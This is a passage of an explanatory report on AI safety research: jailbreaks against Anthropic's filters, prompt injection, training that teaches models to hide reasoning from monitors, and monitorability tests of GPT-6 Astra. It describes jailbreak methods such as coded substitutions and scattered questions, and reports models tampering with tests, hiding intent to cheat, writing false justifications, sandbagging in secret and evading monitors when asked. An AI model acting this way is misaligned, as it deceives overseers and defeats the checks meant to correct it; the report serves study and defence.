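Neither proof establishes how much effort an attack takes or how much it damages the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured the damage from two attacks that split up a request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but it got 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the ability an attacker would want to use. The gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

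### Training a filter on disguised requests

The most direct defence is normalisation, which means deciphering a disguised request before screening it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a filter that does this. It stopped 94.05% of jailbreak attempts, 36 to 65% more than the existing filters in the comparison. This figure does not measure false alarms, since a program that blocked every request would score 100%. Such a filter also depends on being able to reverse the disguise, as did the spam tools that turned "V1agra" back into "Viagra".

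Anthropic instead trained its filters on disguised examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted kinds included explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, while the forbidden ones included acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of each kind. Other programs varied these by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak methods, sometimes several at once. A model also generated new attacks for the training data.

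The result was two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had trained further. One read the user's request and had also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot or to make the answer unreadable without the request. The other read the answer as the chatbot wrote it and estimated at each step how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. To cover a new danger, Anthropic could change the list and generate new examples.

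Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red teaming. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all the questions. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720. None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

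The reports that came closest mostly used two methods. One was to reword the question until it looked innocent, much as Graham had expected spammers to do with their advertisements. The other was to get a very long answer, which earned points from the automatic grader because of its length. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the attackers mainly exploited the grading and that many high-scoring answers would have been of limited use.

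The classifiers prevented more harmful answers than the model's own safety training did. On a sample of the red teamers' requests, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. Safety training lowered the rate to 14%. Adding the request classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Even the 16% rate is low because the participants had already weakened many questions to get them past the filters.

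However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, making it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system from a smaller model, with more examples of harmless content. They tested it on chemical weapons questions, using 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods that were not used in the training variants. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to less than 5% with them. The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

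The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the low refusal rate come from different systems, though people often cite them together. The practical version, which had the low refusal rate, was tested only against a fixed list of automated attacks.

Even so, the results support training on disguised text. The classifiers blocked more attacks when Sharma and colleagues altered the training examples in more ways, and they also blocked kinds of attack they had not been trained on. This is better evidence than Lowd and Meek had for retraining spam filters, though in both studies the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new filter.

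### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the pair of classifiers. Attackers could get past the classifier that screened requests by scattering the parts of a question through a long harmless text and telling the model to put them together. They could get past the classifier that screened answers by asking the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones. This second method is coded language, and like the code words of Operation Google, it worked because the text looked harmless to a reader who had not seen the list of substitutions.

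In this case, the list was in the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request. They later reduced the computation needed by having a small classifier check all traffic first and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. In the final version, a still simpler program called a probe does the first check and passes on about 5.5%.

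Red teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 18.71 | 0.073% | 100 |
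| Exchange classifier | 8.85 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 8.78 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 5.05 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The breach rates are based on very few breaches. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 attempts. At the older system's rate it would have had about 4, so the difference could be due to chance. Together, the three newer systems had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, which makes a real improvement more likely.

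It is less clear that reading the request was the reason. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers than the older system did, which is why it took more computation to run. The two systems protected different versions of Claude, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. Reading the request is still a plausible explanation because the older system failed against disguises that a reader could understand only by seeing the request.

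Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but in their own tests the older pair's rate was only 0.073%. On that comparison, most of the reduction came before the new design. The added computing fell much more. If the older pair added about as much computing as the 2025 classifiers, nearly a quarter of the model's own, the final system would add less than 1%.

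The probe adds little computation because it reuses numbers the protected model has already computed while reading and writing. It combines them using the formula from the film-review example. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

A probe also avoids an assumption in both proofs, that the filter cannot examine the model's internals. A model that answers a disguised request has to work out what it means, and some trace of that meaning may appear in its internal numbers even if another program could not decode the text. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that a probe and a separate classifier tended to miss different attacks and did better together than either did alone. The probe on its own raised more false alarms on harmless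 scientific questions.

### Attacks that still got through

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found only one serious breach and no universal jailbreak. Participants in the paid programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers and no probe, but outside experts later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that another group with better tools would also fail.

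*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a more serious failure. It tested known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, all of which Anthropic protects with these classifiers. One method got 92 to 100% of exchanges past the latest deployed classifier and reduced the model's capability by less than 5%. Complex ciphers got 52 to 92% past it but reduced the model's capability by about a third. Most other methods rarely worked.

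With only 25 requests, each one accounts for four percentage points, so the exact rates are uncertain. The small loss in the model's capability is still important, because it means that at least one attack can beat the filter without spoiling the answer. Defenders could previously hope that any disguise strong enough to do the first would also do the second, and this still seems true of ciphers to some extent.

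### GPT-6 Astra and repeated attempts

Anthropic's tests measured filters around a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests run with the production filters switched off, so the results show how well Astra itself refuses. Someone attacking the public product would face further safeguards. The system card also reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

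In the first test, OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cyberattacks, written by other AI models. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data for Astra. This matters because a model can resist attacks like those it trained on and still fail on others, as Claude v1.3 did. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra and lower ones for its predecessors, but the comparison favours Astra because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

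The second test used attackers that conversed with the model and adapted to its replies. OpenAI had also kept these attackers out of training, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained with. It counted Astra as successful after a given number of attempts only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this stricter measure, which is closer to a real defender's position, since an attacker may need only one success.

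OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the ones it should obey. In the indirect form, the attacker puts those instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18.

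Even with a failure rate that low, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows with each attempt. The next table shows that chance, assuming every attempt is independent and equally likely to work.

| Attempts | Failure rate of 3.77% | Failure rate of 0.21% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 43.8% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 97.9% | 19.0% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 87.8% |

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the figures in the table. On some tasks, though, every attack in a set may fail, however often the attacker repeats it.

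Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation with 1,810 selected attacks. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards enabled and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement, by a factor of about three, is much smaller than on OpenAI's internal test. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that the internal test uses the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, as OpenAI's training against prompt injection. Gray Swan's figures are probably a better guide to how well Astra would resist attacks from other sources.

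These results suggest that limiting repeated attempts would help, although neither company tested such a limit directly. In Anthropic's last round, red teamers made about 198,000 attempts and achieved one serious breach. If nearly all of those attempts triggered the filter, and the provider closed each account after it triggered the filter 100 times, a single attacker would need almost 2,000 accounts to make that many attempts. Lowd and Meek's spammers faced a similar burden in the number of test emails they had to send.

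Such a limit makes it harder to find a jailbreak but does little once somebody has found one and shared it. It also works poorly against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker needs no account with the AI company and can leave the same instructions on thousands of web pages. Each AI agent that reads one of those pages gives the attacker another attempt.

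## How training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, 2025–2026

People disguise requests to chatbots on purpose, but training can make a model's reasoning less revealing without anyone intending it. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, and leaving out an incriminating thought can earn one. A monitor can't recover that thought by decoding the text, because the text doesn't contain it.

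### Why a penalty on reasoning can backfire

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program called a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Nobody shows the model how to do the task, so it may find a way to score well that the developer did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests may tamper with the tests.

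Suppose a monitor reads the model's chain of thought, and the developer lowers the reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing less about what it is doing. Both changes have the same effect on the penalty, because it depends only on the text.

In the following example, a model earns 1 point for passing the tests. Honest work passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. The monitor catches every plan to cheat that the model writes down.

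| What the model does | Average reward, no penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the heavier penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating still earns the most. The penalty could work if the model never tried cheating silently, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. It could also work if the model needed to write out its reasoning to cheat successfully. For example, if silent cheating passed the tests only 20% of the time, honest work would earn more reward. Penalties are therefore more likely to remove what Korbak and colleagues describe as reasoning that a model writes out of habit than reasoning that it has to write down.

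### OpenAI's coding experiment

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks, with rewards for making tests pass. The model found two shortcuts that worked on many of the tasks. One ended the program early in a way the testing software counted as a success, and the other made the software skip the tests.

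The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was checking. It caught 60% of this cheating when it could read only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. A command to skip a test can look routine in the code, but the model may have written its purpose in the chain of thought.

Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. They further trained two copies of an earlier version of the model on tasks where it tended to cheat. One copy's reward depended only on the task, while the other also lost reward if the monitor found an intent to cheat in its reasoning. The second copy solved more tasks honestly than the first, but with enough training it still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

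A developer who watched only the monitor would have seen flags fall towards zero, just as they would if the cheating had stopped. To know whether it had stopped, the developer would have needed to check separately what the model did.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues produced the same problem in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training against a monitor, the model cheated in 86.3% of its attempts at short programming tasks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating attempts and 2.9% of the others. The researchers chose this version of the model because it cheated often and hid it well, so their result confirms that this can happen but doesn't show how often it would.

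### Other kinds of training pressure

A monitor's verdict is not the only thing that can change how a model reasons:

- Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, found that models penalised for particular wording could learn to express the same reasoning in other words.
- Drori and colleagues found in 2025 that supervising only a model's outputs could also make its chain of thought less revealing.
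- Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found in 2026 that training models on documents about a monitor could lead them to reveal less in their reasoning, although the models saw far more such material than ordinary training would probably include.

Developers may also reward a model for reasoning briefly, since every extra word takes computing time. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to write less. Another model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could follow it. On a set of difficult science questions, the average combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The drop was modest, but the reward that caused it was meant to save money and had nothing to do with monitoring.

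The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning is less clear when nobody penalises the reasoning. OpenAI earlier reported that such training did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) is less reassuring. It examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can follow instructions about the form or content of that reasoning (controllability).

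Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's ability to control its reasoning. Neither measure shows that a model is hiding anything, and OpenAI calls both imperfect, but it still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The two OpenAI findings are compatible, since a model could gain the ability to control its reasoning before anything led it to use that ability against a monitor.

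### Chains of thought that OpenAI graded by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let some graders read the chains of thought of models in training. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found the problem by scanning past training runs with a program it had built to detect this kind of error.

The pressure was probably weaker than in Baker's experiment, where the monitor looked specifically for plans to cheat. A grader that happens to see the reasoning may ignore it, or may give a lower score because of a worrying remark.

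OpenAI saw no clear sign of harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. When OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, the monitorability score did not change. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and added information in response to its questions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have added. The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect, but not a small effect on something rare.

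For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. In the review's hypothetical example, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader gives a lower score only in those cases. The grader would then penalize 15 attempts in every million, which is too few to show up in OpenAI's measurements but might be enough in a very large training run to teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the error made the models suppress such remarks.

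The comparison of graders also had limited precision. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access, given slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. The reviewer thinks those two might disagree 3% of the time. If so, the comparison could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, in which case changing 1% of the scores on 1.5% of the attempts would involve about 1.5 billion tokens.

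OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately exposed reasoning to graders. All but one exposed reasoning in more attempts than had been affected for any released model, and the experiments did not noticeably change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions about a model's goals might be affected differently, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test them.

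Even if the models had learned to suppress such admissions, a monitor would probably still detect them reasoning about a harmful action as they carried it out. The greater loss would be evidence about what the models were inclined to do. Later models trained on their outputs might also learn to suppress such admissions.

The reviewer considers the conclusion reasonable if the undisclosed details are favourable, but says the published evidence would not persuade someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

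### Similar errors at Anthropic

Anthropic made this kind of mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected far fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning to the reward, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

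Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of the inputs contained reasoning that should have been excluded, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of the samples, so the same check would have caught it at most about 1% of the time. An automated test could cover much more by changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checking whether the reward changes.

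These errors may not be the main reason a model writes less of its reasoning down. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less than OpenAI's largely because they do not distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so training on the answers affects both. He offered this in a post as an informal judgement, without an experiment to test it. In the same post, he praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed its own error, which even well-informed outsiders had not been able to detect.

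### Keeping monitors out of the reward

Some developers respond to this risk by using monitors to detect misconduct but not to calculate the reward. OpenAI included this separation in the guidelines for reinforcement learning it published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, but a separate monitoring system can still alert staff and pause a training run.

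As other ways to reduce reward hacking, the guidelines recommend checking training data, both with AI agents and by hand, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. A grader can do this without access to the reasoning if the cheating is visible in the model's actions.

A developer who avoids penalising the chain of thought may know about a fault and be unable to correct it in the most direct way. Suppose a monitor finds plans to skip tests in 2% of attempts. Penalising those attempts would be quickest, but it would reward the model for leaving the plan out of its reasoning. The developer must instead make the tests harder to skip or write a check that detects the trick in the code. If the misconduct is visible only in the reasoning, neither may be possible and the fault may remain. Baker and colleagues called this disadvantage a "monitorability tax".

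This separation does not remove the pressure completely. A developer who keeps changing the training tasks until the monitor stops flagging anything is also selecting for a model that raises no flags. Redwood Research warns that selecting against visible reward hacking may favour forms that developers are more likely to miss. This pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from penalising every flagged attempt, because a developer changes the tasks far less often than a grader scores attempts.

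OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that has adopted the practice, though its accidental grading shows that a policy does not ensure compliance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company checks monitorability during training and before deployment. Anthropic treats exposure of the reasoning as an error it should report. However, Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought, and that preserving it was not a top priority for the company.

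As of autumn 2025, two other developers, Google DeepMind and xAI, had not said publicly whether they trained against the chain of thought. Skaf and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has rewarded its models for coherent reasoning. Such a reward does not necessarily punish a model for admitting misconduct, but it does train the text that a monitor reads.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

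Training might also make reasoning more revealing. The obvious way is to reward a model when a monitor judges it correctly, but Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which this brought only small and inconsistent gains. Their own method rewards reasoning that helps predict what the model will do next, without using a monitor in the reward.

The model attempts the same task several times. For each attempt, the method compares the probability of the answer after its own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning from all the attempts. Suppose one of four answers has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from the other attempts. The average of all four probabilities is 0.3, and the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.3, or about 0.98. For longer answers, the method divides the result by the length. If the reasoning is so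 vague that the answer is equally probable whichever attempt's reasoning comes before it, the reward is zero.

Reasoning that leaves out a decision to cheat will tend to score badly, because it does little to predict the cheating. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model if a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different answers, so that the model cannot easily invent a private code.

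Anwar and colleagues applied the method to the small model that had learned to hide its cheating:

| Version of the model | Attempts that cheated | Correct solutions | Cheating attempts caught | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| With the reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the reward and the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

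With both parts of the method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating attempts. Using the reward alone led to less cheating and better detection, but the monitor also flagged a fifth of the attempts that involved no cheating, and the model solved fewer tasks correctly.

The method also recovered some of the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had lost when it learned to be brief. On the science questions, one version reversed 56% of the drop in average rating and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. Leaving the monitor out of the reward at least avoids teaching the model what that monitor looks for.

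## What tests have found about hidden reasoning in AI models, 2025–2026

As OpenAI's coding experiment showed, fewer flags from a monitor don't prove that a model is misbehaving less. To measure how much a monitor misses, researchers need tests in which they already know what the model did and can check whether the monitor detects it. OpenAI published such tests in December 2025. Its models' reasoning was fairly readable on these tests at first, but the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, left out much more of the information a monitor needs.

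### Tests with a known answer

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes 13 evaluations, which cover 24 task settings by OpenAI's count. In each, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The result depends on both the model and the monitor, since even completely honest reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete, though. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that also knows this can still follow the working.

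Intervention tests compare runs that differ in one respect. Researchers might add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as the answer a professor supposedly gave, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model. More realistic versions add a patient's own diagnosis to medical notes, or present an anecdote the model has to judge as the user's own.

Process tests use maths and physics problems that have hard-to-guess answers and only a few known routes to a solution. Experts list the theorems that each route requires. A model that gets the answer right has almost certainly used one of those routes, and the monitor has to find evidence of that route.

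In outcome-property tests, the result shows what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes every check, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of cheating.

### How g-mean² works

All three kinds of test use a score called g-mean², which is the share of bad cases the monitor catches (the true positive rate) multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears (the true negative rate). A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 95% of the harmless ones scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Flipping a coin would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0 because it would clear no harmless cases.

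The score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so researchers can compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does. For the same reason, a high score doesn't mean that most flags are correct. The monitor in the first section's example, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, would score 0.94, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct because misconduct was so rare.

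Guan and colleagues adjust the score for two of the three kinds of test. In a process test, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model took a wrong route, since it may have made an arithmetic error. That leaves no reliable negative cases, so they set the true negative rate to 1.

In an intervention test, nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets the full true-positive score, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85. This scoring is lenient because the hint may have caused a larger share. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint causes 94% of the hinted answers, and a monitor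 could miss a quarter of those and still get the full score.

### Results for models up to late 2025

In almost every setting, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers. A monitor that read all three generally did best. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

Monitors still struggled to detect some behaviour. OpenAI reports very low scores on the anecdote test, which checks whether a monitor can tell that a model is siding with the user to please them. Guan and colleagues also found that monitors did miss lies in tasks where the model lacked a tool or an image it needed and could claim to have finished. A lie like that takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to write about it in its reasoning. In the other outcome-property tests, the misses they examined seemed to come from incorrect labels.

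OpenAI's models scored higher than the three models from other developers in the comparison, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, and reasoning in their own family's style may be easier for them to follow. The comparison also left out models whose developers show outsiders only summaries of the reasoning, including the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 series.

Developers can often make reasoning easier to monitor by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is nearly as capable but needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax", a phrase that Baker and colleagues had used for what developers give up by not penalising the chain of thought. OpenAI trained each model in this experiment only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

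To check that the tests could detect a decline, the researchers rewarded one model for uninformative reasoning, and its score fell sharply. When they penalised another for mentioning three particular topics, the effect showed up in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a smaller set could easily have missed it.

The tests can also show a decline that isn't real. During one large training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the test was counting ordinary wrong answers as deliberate ones. They now use 60% of the runs on each question to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this correction, too few questions remained to report a result for the later part of training.

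### Whether models can control what they write

A model that reveals its plans by habit might still be able to hide them if it had a reason to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tests this ability by pairing ordinary questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. The controllability score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

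In tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, no current leading model followed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest rate was 0.1%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher rate of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8 to 69.3% of the time, so they generally understood them. GPT-5.2, for example, noticed that it had used the forbidden word "XOR" in its reasoning and then used it four more times.

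OpenAI found the low scores reassuring because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning probably can't keep out a whole plan. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores by at most four percentage points. Longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning lowered the scores. OpenAI acknowledged that following instructions about style is only a stand-in for evading a monitor, and that the test might overestimate or underestimate models' real ability to do so.

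Later work suggests that the test underestimated how much control at least some models have over their reasoning. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that two models that anyone can download began their reasoning with "Okay" at least 98% of the time, even when the instructions called for Spanish or capital letters. A chain of thought that began in the usual way tended to continue that way. When the researchers changed how the reasoning opened and provided examples, average compliance with the instructions rose from 8% to 49% for one model and from 3% to 37% for the other.

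These gains were mainly in adding things to the reasoning or changing its style. The ability to leave things out improved less consistently, and across twelve models, those that were good at it tended to be worse at the other tasks. Skill at omission was also more often associated with low monitorability, while skill at adding and restyling tended to go with higher monitorability. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting omission separately. An average score could rise because a model has learned to write in capitals, which hides nothing from a monitor.

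### GPT-6 Astra's controllability

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports that Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures cover only chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the 0.3% that The Decoder reports for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was for reasoning of 10,000 characters, isn't comparable.

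The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test and found a rise from 48% to 93%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but both show a large increase. Astra also improved on all eight types of instruction that OpenAI tested, so the rise wasn't limited to harmless changes of style. But part of the rise may reflect control that earlier models had and the test didn't bring out.

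In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a question about a historical figure and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the correct answer. Recalling a name takes few steps, and Astra could probably do it without writing anything relevant, so the example doesn't show that the description concealed any reasoning.

OpenAI hasn't explained the increase. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

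### Astra under ordinary conditions

OpenAI separates tests that don't try to change what the model reveals to a monitor from tests that encourage the model to evade the monitor. In the first group, a monitor reading only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The main reason was that Astra's reasoning was often short, and sometimes empty, and left out or weakened evidence that the monitor needed. On several tests the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

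It remained on two tests, including the one that adds a patient's own diagnosis to the medical notes. On that test, Astra's answers moved towards the patient's diagnosis, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for it. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workarounds as normal code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI says this wording isn't necessarily deliberate.

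Other developers' models have also left out what influenced them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's April 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Models that Anthropic rewarded for following hints to wrong answers often wrote false justifications for those answers. The percentages may overstate how much the written reasoning left out, because a later study by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it.

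OpenAI released Astra partly because it seemed to misbehave less than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so part of the difference could be misconduct that the monitor missed. That probably explains little of it, because the serious category covers visible actions, such as deleting data without permission, and monitors that read only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

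Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI found signs of such suspicion in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It counted only suspicions that the models wrote down, so it may have missed others in a model that writes less.

### When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor

The tests in the second group measure what Astra can do when asked to misbehave, not how often it would misbehave on its own. OpenAI didn't show the monitors the instruction to misbehave.

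| What OpenAI asked Astra to do | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy computer system, after learning that a monitor reads its reasoning | Caught far fewer attacks than the 100% it caught when Astra didn't know about the monitor | Caught all of them |
| Escape a restricted workspace and disable a monitoring program | Missed some, especially when Astra reasoned briefly | Caught all of them |
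| Sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's internal services | Missed substantially more than with GPT-5.6 Sol | Caught nearly all |
| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it | Caught fewer than 11% | Caught almost none |
| Do badly on coding tasks and hide it | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

An attack leaves evidence in the commands a model runs, so a monitor can catch it even if the reasoning is blank. A deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake, so a monitor can tell them apart only from the reasoning. The monitors in the last column also differed, because OpenAI used the first stage of its general monitoring system in the two sandbagging tests, while the other tests used monitors built for them. A specialised sandbagging monitor with access to everything might have done better than the table suggests. OpenAI still concludes that it probably couldn't reliably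 catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

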